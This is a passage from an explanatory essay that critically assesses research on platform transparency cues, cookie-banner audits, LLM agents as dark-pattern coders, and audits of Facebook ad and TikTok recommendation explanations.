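Recommendation cues do worst on co-presence and traceability. They concern the decisions that users encounter most often, but an advertising cue is four times as likely to be visible beside its item. Platforms do not seem to place recommendation cues unusually deep, since a third were in settings or documentation, the same proportion as in the whole collection. More of them were in menus (58%), however, so a recommendation cue is typically two taps further away than an advertising cue, one to open a menu and one to open a panel.

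Governance supplied 9 of the 11 contestable cues, so the overall figure of 5% for contestability depends heavily on how many governance cues the researchers found. If each decision type had equal weight, that figure would rise to 11%. The weighting matters much less for co-presence, which would rise from 18% to 19% or 20%, and for traceability, which would rise from 14% to 15%.

Governance cues include warnings on other people's posts, where the reader may have no decision to appeal. The 31% figure therefore doesn't show what share of moderation decisions platforms allow people to appeal. Measuring how often people can appeal a removal would require a collection of removal notices.

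The definition also partly explains the low figure for recommendations. A person who dislikes a suggested video will usually want to stop similar ones from appearing, which the codebook counts as control rather than an appeal. An appeal would make more sense for a creator whose posts the system had stopped recommending, but a panel meant for viewers doesn't help creators.

### The zero for advertising

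The most surprising number in the table is the zero for advertising. Google, which owns YouTube, lets users challenge ads. According to Google's *Report an ad*, the user opens "More" or "Info" on an ad, selects "Report ad", gives a reason and submits a form. Google confirms the report by email, and its Trust & Safety team checks whether the ad violates a policy. In its YouTube help, Google also invites viewers to report ads that are inappropriate or break its rules. Guo and Wei count an explicit report route as contestability, so one would expect YouTube's ads to supply at least one case.

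The coding may explain the discrepancy. The four percentages for user agency (55, 29, 11 and 5) add up to 100, which suggests that each cue received a single agency code. The researchers could then have coded a menu with both "Block ad" and "Report ad" only as a content-level action, which would have left the report option out of the results. They may also have treated "Report ad" as an ordinary button with no algorithmic relevance.

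Alternatively, they may have counted only challenges to the automated decision itself. Google's form lets someone complain that an ad is a phishing attempt, but not dispute the inference that led the system to target them. Under that stricter definition, zero could be correct and would be an interesting result about targeting, though it would not mean that users have no way to complain about an ad.

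Even without this problem, zero out of 67 would be weak evidence for "never". If the 67 cues were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%. They are not, so the uncertainty could be larger.

### Four functions

Guo and Wei then name four functions that the attributes can serve. A cue supports legibility if it helps the user recognise that the platform made a decision and get some idea of why. It supports control if the user can influence what happens next, verifiability if they can check a claim, and contestability if they can challenge an outcome. The panel on our bread video offers legibility and some control, but not verifiability or contestability.

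By their assessment, 82% of the cues support legibility, 14% verifiability and 5% contestability. They do not give a total for control, but 45% of the cues offer some kind of action. They conclude that platforms put more effort into making decisions legible than into making themselves accountable for them. The gap is even wider among recommendation cues, of which 86% support legibility, 7% are traceable and 2% are contestable.

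The verifiability figure is the share of cues with a hook, and the contestability figure is the share with a report or appeal route, so both are new names for attributes already counted. One of the paper's more striking statistics, that 83% of legible cues have no means of verification, adds little for the same reason. It comes from comparing the same 29 traceable cues with the roughly 172 legible cues instead of all 210.

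Legibility is different because it requires a judgement about what a cue would convey to a reader. Guo and Wei did not test whether users understood the cues, so their 82% is the share of cues that two researchers thought could inform someone. The true share could be much lower if people misread labels that seem obvious to specialists.

The paper also has a table rating how eight design choices strengthen or weaken each function. For example, Guo and Wei rate putting a cue in an overflow menu as worse for legibility and control, and adding a consequence statement as better for both. They think moving an explanation to a documentation portal lowers legibility and control but may improve verifiability, presumably because a longer page has room for more detail. They based these ratings on their own reasoning and did not show users different designs or observe what people did before and after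 a change.

Most of the ratings are plausible, but some depend on an unstated comparison. Guo and Wei rate a personalised reason with no trace as reducing verifiability. That is true compared with a reason that links to the user's history, but such a reason is arguably more verifiable than no explanation, since "Because you watched similar videos" is a claim someone could investigate. An experiment testing the rating would have to specify the alternative design.

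### "Compliance by displacement"

The data support part of Guo and Wei's claim that platforms put their explanations where few users will go. Most of the cues they found were outside the feed, especially the recommendation cues, and the settings and documentation pages typically took four or five steps to reach. Anyone with the same apps could check the routes to these pages.

The word "displacement" implies that the cue was once somewhere better, or could have been, but a single round of screenshots cannot show whether it moved. "Compliance" implies that the platform was meeting an obligation, but the counts include voluntary features as well as any the law requires. The phrase also suggests a motive, which the codebook does not measure.

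There are innocent reasons for putting an explanation in a menu. Phone screens are small, and an explanation under every post would take up space that people want for the posts. Users interviewed for *To Explain Or Not To Explain* (2025) said they preferred to choose when a recommendation came with an explanation, and one complained that important posts fall behind when there is too much else on the page. A panel two taps away suits this preference quite well if users know it exists, but the preference does little to justify a help page at depth five.

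The law also explains some of the pattern. Solarova and colleagues note that the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, so a company that puts the description there is complying. The law requires more for advertising. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) contrasts the duty to explain in general how a recommender system works with the duty to give meaningful information about who each ad is aimed at. This may be one reason advertising cues are co-present so much more often, although outside Europe it would apply only where companies use the same design.

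Dong and colleagues accept extra steps as legitimate when they protect an account or support an informed decision. A confirmation screen before someone resets all their recommendations would be an example. Making people tap four times to read why they saw a video is harder to justify on those grounds.

Better evidence of intent would come from inside a company. If a platform tested two designs, learned that far fewer people opened the explanation in one of them, and chose that design for this reason, that would be displacement in the full sense. Repeated screenshots could provide weaker evidence, for instance if explanations moved deeper soon after a law took effect while the buttons for sharing and buying stayed where they were. Without such evidence, depth can show only that an explanation is inconvenient, and it seems fair to criticise a platform for that without claiming to know why it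 happened.

### How firm the numbers are

Two coders who follow the same path will probably count the same taps and notice the same appeal link, but they may disagree about whether a cue gives a reason or only discloses. "Based on your activity" could be coded as a reason, because it mentions something the user did, or as a disclosure that the platform personalises the feed. A few dozen such decisions could change the balance between the 46% of cues that disclose and the 41% that give reasons.

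Researchers usually check such decisions by having two people code the same items independently. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading for rare attributes, because two coders who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

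Suppose each of two coders marks 5% of cues as contestable. If they chose at random, they would still agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of the cues. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the coders actually agreed on 95% of the cues, kappa would be only (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.47.

Guo and Wei do not report kappa or any other agreement figure for their 210 cues in the version they posted on February 3, 2026. Guo did report one in his study of cookie-consent banners, where two people coded 96 banner snapshots and reached a respectable kappa of 0.78, but that study used a different codebook, so the figure cannot be applied to the cues. The lack of an agreement figure matters most for the small categories. If a second coder had classified five of the 11 contestable cues differently, that category would have shrunk by almost half, whereas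 five changes among the 103 menu cues would have reduced that category by only about 5%.

The two researchers also pool the six platforms and do not rank them. This is prudent given how much apps vary, but readers cannot tell which companies are responsible for a result. The platforms may differ considerably. *Context-Aware Visualization for Explainable AI Recommendations in Social Media* (2025) reports that X explained its ads but not the posts or accounts it recommended, while Instagram explained ads, posts and its Explore page but not its short videos or suggested accounts. The ten co-present recommendation cues could have come from all six apps or from only two, so the 9% average may not describe any one of them well.

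## Can cues be compared fairly between services and over time?

Guo and Wei did not rank the six platforms, but a journalist or regulator would like to know which company explains its decisions best and whether its explanations have improved since last year. To judge this from cue counts, they first need to know that a difference between two counts comes from the companies, and not from who coded the screenshots, which account they used, which week they looked, or how they added up the cues.

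### Disagreement between coders

Coders agree much more on some questions than on others. In *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025) sorted the cookie banners of 2,579 websites mainly by which buttons each banner had. Three people coded 200 of the sites, and their agreement was 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two coders.

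Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, gave their coders the harder task of identifying deceptive design, or dark patterns, which are interfaces that mislead people or wear them down until they do what the company prefers. Two coders examined the websites of 20 data brokers, which trade in personal information, and reached a kappa of only 0.52. After discussing their disagreements, they coded another 20 sites and reached 0.74. One of them then coded the remaining 60 alone.

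Differences between coders matter most when a team divides the work by platform. Suppose one researcher codes Facebook and treats "Based on your activity" as a reason, while a colleague codes TikTok and treats the same words as only a disclosure. If each app has 35 cues and eight of them use this wording, Facebook will appear to give reasons 23 percentage points more often than TikTok. The team can avoid this by assigning each coder some of the cues from every platform.

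### Different screens for different people

Two careful researchers can also record different cues because the company shows them different screens. Instagram launched its Your Algorithm page in the United States in December 2025, with other countries to follow, according to Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025). A researcher in Chicago could have recorded a list of inferred interests and a control for editing it, while a colleague in Berlin following the same procedure on the same day would have found neither.

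A user's age can also affect which cues appear. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*, reports that from December 2026 Instagram will let Americans aged 13 to 17 switch off recommendations, as part of Meta's settlement with US states. Teenagers who do so will see only posts from accounts they follow, newest first. A researcher using such an account would find few recommendation cues because there would be few recommendations to explain.

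The best way to isolate the effect of location is to visit the same service from two places. Grossman and colleagues did this for cookie banners, using internet addresses in Paris and New York. Of 1,003 EU and UK websites reachable from both, 139 (13.9%) treated the two visitors differently, and 115 of those showed the New York visitor no banner. A researcher who visited only from New York could wrongly conclude that these 115 websites offered no choice about tracking.

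Interfaces also differ between devices. In *A Comparative Study of Dark Patterns Across Mobile and Web Modalities*, Gunawan, Pradeep and colleagues compared the mobile app, mobile website and desktop website of 105 popular services and found that many deceptive designs varied between versions. *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces* (2026) concludes from this study that an audit of a single version can miss harms, especially in privacy settings and cancellation. Guo and Wei covered only mobile apps, so their results may not hold for someone who uses YouTube or LinkedIn on a laptop.

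Companies also test new designs by showing them to only some users. In June 2026 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described several new ways to open the Your Algorithm page, including dragging the home screen down. Some were already in testing, and he said "some might not work" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*).

Suppose a company shows a new cue to a random 10% of accounts. A researcher with one account has a 10% chance of seeing it. With ten accounts, the chance that at least one has the cue is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and it takes 22 accounts to reach 90%. But a researcher whose only account is in the test group will credit the platform with a cue that nine in ten users do not have. It would help if researchers used several accounts and reported how many had each cue.

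### Redesigns

Your Algorithm began as a control for Reels, Instagram's short videos. *Instagram Introduces 'Your Algorithm'* (Ziyauddin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 it also covered Feed and Explore. If Instagram puts the same entry in all three places, the number of cue instances rises from one to three, but there is still only one cue type. Anyone comparing instances would report a threefold increase in transparency, although users would have no new information.

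Solarova and colleagues also warn that frequent interface changes can make audit findings obsolete within a short time. Changes to the structure of TikTok's pages often leave the software from earlier audits unusable until somebody repairs it, according to *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025).

A researcher can estimate how much of an apparent change is noise by recording the same screens twice, a few days apart, when a redesign in between is unlikely. If five of 35 cues differ between the two recordings, a difference of five cues between January and July is poor evidence that the company changed anything.

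### Which cues to count

Even with perfect recordings, a service's overall percentage of visible cues depends on its mix of cues. Guo and Wei found that 9% of recommendation cues and 36% of advertising cues were visible beside the item they concerned. Two services could both match these rates exactly, yet the one with mostly advertising cues would have a higher overall percentage than the one with mostly recommendation cues.

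| | Recommendation cues | Advertising cues | Expected co-present cues | Overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First service | 30 | 10 | 2.7 + 3.6 = 6.3 | 16% |
| Second service | 10 | 30 | 0.9 + 10.8 = 11.7 | 29% |

The second service appears almost twice as open, although it labels recommendations and ads at the same rates as the first. If the first service raised its rates to 12% for recommendations and 40% for ads, it would do better than the second on both, but its overall share would still be lower, at 19%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Similarly, an Instagram account with recommendations switched off could appear more transparent than an ordinary account, because advertising cues would make up more of the total.

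Comparing services is fairer when recommendation cues are compared with recommendation cues, or when the same fixed mix of cue types is applied to both services. But this leaves few cues of each type. With ten advertising cues, a single label changes the rate by ten percentage points.

Combining several attributes into one score creates a second problem. For example, 40% of service A's cues might be co-present and 5% traceable, while for service B the figures are 15% and 30%.

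| Weights | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Co-present 0.7, traceable 0.3 | 28 + 1.5 = 29.5 | 10.5 + 9 = 19.5 |
| Co-present 0.3, traceable 0.7 | 12 + 3.5 = 15.5 | 4.5 + 21 = 25.5 |

With equal weights the services tie at 22.5, so which one ranks higher depends on the weights chosen. The right weights can't be determined from screenshots, because readers have different needs. Someone who mostly wants to recognise ads would prefer A, and a journalist who wants to check the platform's claims would prefer B. A published ranking should at least include the separate figures so that readers can apply their own weights.

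Researchers also have to decide whether to count repeated cues. *Identifying Deceptive Patterns Across Three Age Groups* (2026), a study of 30 apps, counted each pattern once per app so that repeated instances would not skew the frequencies. This rule stops a platform from gaining credit by copying one label to many screens. However, it also ignores how often people encounter each cue, which researchers could account for only with recordings of ordinary use.

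The reports that platforms publish under the EU's Digital Services Act do not solve these problems, because their formats and methods of adding up cases have also differed (*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, 2026).

### ConsentDiff

Nobody has yet followed a large set of feed cues over time. The fullest attempt at similar repeated measurement is ConsentDiff, which Guo used to study cookie-consent banners. It tracks both what companies promise in their privacy policies and the choices their banners offer.

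Of the 2,400 websites, 900 were in the EU, 1,000 in a North American group labelled US–CA, and 500 elsewhere. On each monthly visit, the program opened the site in a fresh browser profile, with an IP address from the site's region, and waited up to ten seconds for a banner. The nine rounds produced 21,600 snapshots.

A classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories, then used the page's code and a screenshot to assign each banner to one of five patterns: scroll walls, accordions (sections that unfold), multi-step dialogues, pre-ticked boxes and hidden reject buttons. Guo tested the classifier on 240 snapshots labelled by people, including the 96 that two people had coded. He reports F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of the program's labels that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases it finds). F1 averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.78 for hidden reject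 buttons to 0.90 for scroll walls.

Errors of this size are tolerable in a single count but make it hard to measure change over time. Only 61% of the banners that the classifier labelled as hiding the reject button kept that label the next month, and Guo describes the pattern as comparatively unstable. The classifier's mistakes alone could produce this figure. Its precision for hidden reject buttons was 0.80 and its recall was 0.76, so if no banner changed and the errors were independent from month to month, about 0.80 × 0.76 = 61% of the labels would persist. A classifier tends to repeat its mistakes on identical banners, so some of the changes are probably real, but we can't tell how many from the published figures.

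### The alignment score

ConsentDiff's main measure is a score, A, for how well a banner matches the company's promises:

A = Σ w × 1[c ⇒ u]

Here c is a promise in the privacy policy, u is the banner feature that would fulfil it, and w is a weight. The bracket equals 1 if the implication "if the company promises c, then the banner has u" holds, and 0 otherwise. The weights add up to 1, so A runs from 0 to 1.

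Take an online shop whose privacy policy promises that visitors can easily refuse tracking, that tracking is off until they agree, and that they can change their minds later. Its banner has two buttons, "Accept all" and "Settings". To refuse optional tracking, a visitor opens "Settings", where the boxes are already empty, and presses "Save". A link at the bottom of the site reopens the banner.

| Feature of the banner | Weight | Does the shop have it? | Contribution |
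|---|---|---|---|
| Visible "Reject all" button | 0.4 | No | 0 |
| Optional tracking off by default | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 |
| Refusal in two steps or fewer | 0.2 | Yes | 0.2 |
| Way to reopen the choice or withdraw consent | 0.1 | Yes | 0.1 |
| **A** | | | **0.6** |

Guo does not derive the weights from data on what matters to users. With equal weights the shop would score 0.75.

The median score was 0.09 higher in the EU than in the US–CA group (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.11). News and social sites scored higher than shops. Guo also studied changes after regulators announced enforcement, using difference-in-differences, which compares the change at affected sites with the change at other sites over the same period to remove any trend the two groups share. The share of banners with a visible "Reject all" button rose by 9.3 percentage points, the share with pre-ticked boxes fell by 4.8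 points, and A rose by 0.04. The groups had not been diverging beforehand, which supports the interpretation that enforcement caused these changes. But Guo does not name the announcements, so readers cannot check which sites they affected.

### What the score can hide

Suppose the shop deletes every promise from its privacy policy and leaves the banner alone. Its score rises from 0.6 to 1, because "if c, then u" is true whenever c is false, so a promise the shop doesn't make counts as kept. If the formula is instead read as including only promises the shop has made, there is nothing to add up and the weights cannot sum to 1, so the score is undefined. Guo does not explain which reading he used.

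A therefore measures consistency rather than openness, and a regulator who used it to find suspicious sites might overlook the least forthcoming companies. Reporting two numbers would be better, namely how many promises a company makes and what share of them its banner fulfils. The same would apply to any score for the truth of stated reasons on social media, since a platform that gave no reasons would have no false ones.

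Missing banners are a bigger problem when comparing regions. Guo reports the share of all snapshots in which the program found a banner, but the share of loaded pages in which it found none.

| Region | Snapshots | Banner found (all snapshots) | No banner (loaded pages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 8,100 | 76% | 19% |
| US–CA | 9,000 | 47% | 48% |
| Other | 4,500 | 64% | 43% |

For the EU and US–CA, the two shares add up to 95%, and pages that failed to load could account for the rest. For "Other" they add up to 107%, which is impossible. If 43% of loaded pages had no banner, the program could have found banners on at most 57% of 4,500 pages, or 2,565, but the paper reports 2,862. The 43% may be 34% with its digits swapped, which would fit. The mistake does not directly affect the gap between the EU and US–CA, but the paper's corrections for missing banners rely on such rates.

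When the program found no banner, either the site had none or the program failed to trigger it. The program probably failed in some cases, because 27% of these snapshots had script errors. Guo counts any feature the program did not detect as absent. If he applied this rule to whole missing banners, the rule alone could create a gap between the regions. Suppose every banner in both regions scored 0.6 and every missing one scored zero. The EU average would be 0.46 and the US–CA average 0.28. If he instead excluded the snapshots without banners, the comparison covers only US–CA sites that show one, and these may be the sites most attentive to European law.

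The paper corrects for missing banners with inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to observed banners that resemble the missing ones. This helps only if the researcher has recorded the characteristics that matter. Guo also states that the regional gap would shrink by no more than 0.02 even in the worst case, which is hard to believe. More than half of the US–CA snapshots have no banner. In a true worst case, all of these would have scored 1, so the US–CA median would be 1 and the gap would disappear or reverse. The bound must depend on milder assumptions, which the paper does not state.

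The statistical model that Guo fitted to the monthly scores also has a flaw. It gives each website its own baseline, and because a website stays in the same region for all nine months, that baseline absorbs any effect of being in the EU. The model therefore cannot estimate this effect separately, yet Guo reports it as positive and significant. The simple difference in medians does not have this flaw and is better evidence.

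### How other counts of banners compare

Other researchers have counted some of the same features, which allows a rough check. In December 2024, Grossman and colleagues found preselected options on 1.3% of the banners on European sites. The 4.8-point fall in ConsentDiff is larger than that whole share. Guo may have included boxes deeper in the settings, or pre-ticked boxes may have become more common at his comparison sites. False positives could also explain the difference, because when a pattern is rare, even an accurate classifier can produce more false positives than true ones.

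Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) covered a much longer period in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* by replaying archived copies of 11,364 European websites from 25 dates between 2018 and 2024. They followed 2,479 sites on which their software found a banner throughout. The share of these that let visitors both accept and reject rose from 3% to 31%. Following the same sites is a good way to measure change because sites joining or leaving the sample can't shift the average.

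But Grossman and colleagues found both buttons on the first screen of 61% of banners on European sites, just three months after the last date in the archive study. Grossman's team labelled live pages by hand, and half of its European sites came from the 500 most popular. The archive study sampled sites at random within each country and used software on archived pages, which often lack parts of the original. In a manual check of 500 sites, the software captured only 53% of the banners that a person found. The two percentages may both be right, but a difference between a 2023 figure and a 2024 figure is not by itself evidence of progress if they come from different methods.

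The rise from 3% to 31% is more reliable than the 31% itself, as long as the software keeps missing the same things. In one check, however, Dimova and colleagues found that their method missed 41% of banners in 2018 and 50% in 2024. That change is much too small to explain the growth in reject buttons, but a similar change in detection could easily create or hide a difference of a few percentage points.

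### Measuring prominence

A button can be present but easy to overlook. Grossman and colleagues measured this with DeepRare, a computer-vision model that scores each pixel of a screenshot from 0 to 255 for how much it stands out. On the Washington Post's banner, the accept button averaged 161.6 and the reject button 160.9, while the button for managing settings averaged only 84.5.

The researchers counted a banner as manipulative when its accept button stood out at least 7% more than the alternatives. Of 894 banners that appeared to comply with the law, 38% met this criterion. Earlier studies checked only whether the accept button was highlighted, which would have identified 27% of the same banners. The new measure also included the effects of a button's size and position, and of replacing a button with a plain link.

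The 7% threshold is a judgement, because nobody has measured the smallest difference in salience that people notice. The researchers based it on experiments on contrast and size, where the smallest noticeable differences range from 1.6% to 6.8%. But the threshold is explicit and applies equally to every site, and other researchers can change it and recalculate.

In Guo and Wei's codebook, a bold "Sponsored" label and one in pale grey beneath a bright video both have depth zero. A salience score could help because it would distinguish them, although it would still only predict where people look.

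### AI agents as coders

Automated tools could make repeated measurement affordable. Many existing tools search screenshots for known patterns, but the regulators interviewed in *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (Rossi and Parkin, 2026) need evidence of a specific legal violation. A screenshot also can't capture an obstacle that appears only after several clicks. AI agents, programs in which a language model decides what to click next, can follow the whole sequence of clicks.

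Sun and colleagues built an agent on OpenAI's GPT-5 to examine the websites of 456 data brokers. On each site, the agent looked for the way to request a copy of one's personal data under California's privacy law and explored any form it found without submitting it. It saved screenshots and a log of its steps, then judged whether each of eight deceptive patterns was present and cited evidence. The researchers compared its answers with human coding of 100 of the sites.

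The instructions made a large difference. Given only definitions of the patterns, the agent had an F1 of 60.5%. Telling it to act as an auditor helped it find more real cases, but it raised so many false alarms that F1 did not improve. Worked examples raised F1 to 76.9%, and examples with step-by-step reasoning raised it to 80.7%, although this last gain could be due to chance. Many of the examples came from the same 100 sites used to test the agent, so it might do somewhat worse on unfamiliar sites.

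The agent did best on patterns visible on a single screen, with an F1 of 93% for unnecessary steps. It did worst on hidden information, where it found 40.5% of the cases that people had found, though 85% of its positive answers were correct. On the 356 sites that no person had coded, it reported hidden information on 21.1%. If those two rates were the same on these sites, the true share would be about 44% (21.1 × 0.85 / 0.405).

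An agent with this weakness would misrepresent transparency cues, because it would see the labels in the feed but miss panels and settings. If it recorded all 38 of Guo and Wei's co-present cues but only half of the other 172, the co-present share would rise from 18% to 31%, and the platforms would look more open because the agent had missed the cues that were harder to find.

Unfinished visits add to this bias. The agent completed the task on 87% of the 100 test sites and 79% of the others, and Sun and colleagues left the failures out of their rates. In about a tenth of the failures, the agent found no way to make the request. The researchers acknowledge that this might itself be a sign of deceptive design, so the rates may omit some of the worst sites.

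Deceptive design can also influence the agent. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) tested agents on four specially built websites and found that the more capable agents were the most susceptible. An agent that clicks a prominent button leading away from a privacy setting may report that the setting does not exist.

Models newer than GPT-5 would probably overlook less, but about a quarter of the failures in the data-broker study came from security measures such as CAPTCHAs, which are designed to block automated visitors. Better models also make it harder to compare results over time, because a stronger agent in the second year will find cues that the first year's agent missed. Researchers can partly correct for this by saving the first year's screenshots and having the new model code them again. Those screenshots won't include screens the old agent never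 reached, so every round still needs some manual checking.

### Graded standards

Another approach is to define levels of transparency in advance and check which level a system reaches. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, published such a scale in 2022 as IEEE 7001. Schor, Norval and colleagues set out its six levels for ordinary users in *Mind The Gap* (2024).

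| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency |
| 1 | Accessible information on general principles, with scenarios |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's latest activity |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system does in a given situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context |

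A help page about ranking would fit level 1, and a "Why you're seeing this" panel comes close to level 3. The scale avoids a weighted average, but its fixed order of explanation types is also a value judgement. Few people would want a continuous explanation while scrolling through photos. The levels also leave out appeal links and working "Not interested" buttons.

Schor and colleagues surveyed and interviewed people who design algorithmic systems. Participants considered transparency important and hard to achieve. They welcomed guidance, but many did not find the standard's recommendations particularly appropriate. IEEE intended the scale for almost any autonomous system, so its poor fit with some products is not surprising.

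The standard is stricter than a codebook in that it defines transparency as information that is truthful and relevant to the causes of what the system did. A coder can see from a screenshot that TikTok offers a reason, but can't award level 3 without knowing whether the reason is accurate. Each type of decision would also need its own grade, since a platform might explain every ad where it appears but explain its recommendations only on a help page.

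## Do the reasons platforms give match what their systems do?

To check a stated reason, a researcher needs information about the decision from a source other than the platform. Ad buyers know which audience they asked for, and people who run a scripted account know everything that account has done. Researchers have used this knowledge to test explanations on Facebook and TikTok, and on both services they found reasons that did not match what they knew.

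### How a reason can fail

Suppose TikTok recommends a cooking video to a user named Ana and gives the reason "You commented on similar videos". The reason is false if Ana's comments played no part in the recommendation, and incomplete if they contributed along with other factors that TikTok doesn't mention. A reason can also be true but too general. For example, "This video is popular in your country" doesn't explain why TikTok chose this video over other popular ones.

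A platform can avoid giving false reasons by giving vaguer ones. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of telling people they are seeing an ad because the advertiser wants to reach people with Facebook accounts. That reason could hardly be wrong, so it would pass a test that looked only for false reasons, but nobody would learn anything from it.

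### Facebook's ad explanations in 2018

Before a Facebook ad reaches someone, Facebook infers the person's attributes, an advertiser selects the attributes its audience should have, and an auction determines which of the competing ads appears. When Andreou and colleagues did their audit, the panel behind the "Why am I seeing this?" button covered only the advertiser's selection, and even a perfect explanation of that selection would not have shown why one ad beat the others.

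The researchers tested the panel by buying ads and comparing Facebook's explanations with their own targeting settings. They built a browser extension that recorded ads and their explanations, and 35 people installed it, mostly colleagues and relatives. The researchers then targeted these people with ads for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice, usually bidding about three times the price Facebook suggested to make sure the ads were shown. Of 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one participant, producing 254 explanations.

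| What the researchers selected | What Facebook's explanation contained |
|---|---|
| Two or three attributes at once | Only one of them |
| Two attributes of the same type | The one that more Facebook users had |
| People without a certain attribute | No mention of the exclusion |
| An attribute from the data broker Acxiom | Acxiom's name, but not the attribute |
| No location | The user's current location, as a possible reason |

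Facebook's explanations appeared to favor the more common attribute, which made them less useful because a rarer attribute reveals more about whom an advertiser targeted. In one campaign, the researchers selected people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), and the panel mentioned only video games. The loss is greater when the omitted attribute is rare. Learning that an advertiser selected an attribute held by a share p of users conveys log₂(1/p) bits of information, which is the number of times it halves the group of people the advertiser could have meant. An attribute that 90% of users have conveys 0.15 bits, and one that 1% have conveys 6.6.

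An advertiser could have exploited this to target a sensitive interest without revealing it, by adding a very common attribute such as using Facebook on a mobile device, which about two billion people did. Andreou and colleagues raise this as a risk but do not report any advertiser doing it.

The location in the last row of the table is a different kind of failure. Most explanations had one part beginning "One reason you're seeing this ad" and another beginning "There may be other reasons". The researchers call an explanation incorrect if Facebook asserts a reason the advertiser never selected, and misleading if such a reason appears only among the possible ones. They selected no location in 65 campaigns, yet Facebook suggested in every explanation that they might have wanted to reach people in a particular place. They do not think Facebook did this on purpose. They guess that it automatically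 filled in the user's location when the advertiser left the field empty.

Only 14 people received the test ads, but a single explanation that omits a selected attribute is enough to show that Facebook's explanations were not always complete. The sample is weaker evidence for the rule about common attributes. The rule held in all 23 campaigns that tested it, but it might not have held for other attributes.

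Andreou and colleagues also examined the page on which Facebook listed the interests it had inferred about each user. Of the 9,929 explanations they collected for these interests, 97% were too vague for the user to act on. Typically, Facebook told users that they had liked a page related to the interest but didn't name the page. To look for errors, the researchers created an account and used it only to like 22 pages about American politics and television shows. Facebook inferred 27 interests and attributed all of them to liked pages, which was consistent with the account's activity, so this small test found no false explanations.

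### The limits of explaining ads to one person at a time

When the researchers targeted ads at people who had either of two interests, each participant's explanation mentioned only the interest that person had. This is a reasonable answer to "Why am I seeing this ad?", but it doesn't reveal who else the advertiser wanted to reach. A man who is told he saw a job ad because he is interested in engineering cannot tell whether the advertiser excluded women.

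The people with most reason to complain may never see an explanation. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica showed that advertisers could exclude people by race from housing ads on Facebook. Someone in an excluded group would not have received the ad, so they would have had no explanation panel to open. Andreou and colleagues therefore built AdAnalyst, a tool that combines ads and explanations from many users.

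Their audit describes Facebook in 2018. The company expanded its panel the following year, and Meta has since shifted much of the work of finding an audience from advertisers' settings to its own models. The researchers' method is less powerful today because an advertiser who leaves the choice of audience to Meta doesn't know why the ad reached a particular person, and so can't tell whether the explanation is right.

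### TikTok's reasons for recommending a video

Researchers have never been able to check the reasons given for recommendations directly, because nobody outside the company selects the audience for an ordinary video. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) relied instead on what they knew about their own accounts' behavior. They ran sock-puppet accounts on TikTok, some of which did not engage with videos, while others liked videos, shared them or followed their creators. They collected a large set of recommended videos, along with TikTok's explanations where it provided them.

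The researchers assessed the explanations for accuracy and comprehensiveness by comparing them with each account's behaviour and with video metadata such as hashtags. For example, "You liked similar videos" would be inaccurate for an account that had liked nothing. If an account had liked many videos on a topic and TikTok then recommended another, an explanation that left out the likes might not be comprehensive. Comprehensiveness was harder to judge because the researchers had to decide which videos were similar and could not see whether TikTok had used the likes.

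TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account, but that account had never commented on anything. The reason was therefore false every time, however similarity is defined. Mousavi and colleagues report that many other explanations were also incompatible with what the accounts had done.

The 34% figure concerns one sentence on one account, so it is not a general error rate for TikTok's explanations. The same sentence could be right more often for people who comment, but it could also be right by accident. If TikTok attached it to a third of all videos regardless of behaviour, it would always seem plausible on accounts that comment and always be false on accounts that don't. An auditor therefore needs to test both kinds of account to find out whether the sentence has any connection with commenting.

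Some reasons were too general rather than false. The researchers found that TikTok's explanations always included certain reasons unrelated to the individual user, such as "This video is popular in your country". A line that appears in every explanation conveys no information, because a user could predict it without opening the panel.

The general reason may still describe something important. The 2025 study *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* compared accounts that appeared to be in different countries, using a lenient measure that counts two videos as similar if they share a hashtag. Feeds of US accounts were 80–90% similar to one another, but mostly about 65% similar to feeds elsewhere. Location therefore helps explain why Ana's feed differs from one in another country, but not why it differs from her neighbour's.

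TikTok's explanations may also leave out whole categories of reasons. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* reports that *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) found only about 30–50% of recommended videos were personalised to the user's interests. Many of the others were exploratory, shown to see how the user would respond to something new. TikTok also uses "diversification labels" to categorise videos and vary the feed. Wengeler, Katzy-Reinshagen and colleagues (2025) gained access to these labels for *Towards transparent recommender systems*, but TikTok does not publish how much weight each one has.

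None of the reasons TikTok announced in 2022 is that a video differs from what the user usually watches. TikTok (2022) stated that its ranking takes account of what people mark as uninteresting, but its published reasons cover only what attracted the user. Facebook's panel similarly omitted exclusions.

### Error, loose wording or deception

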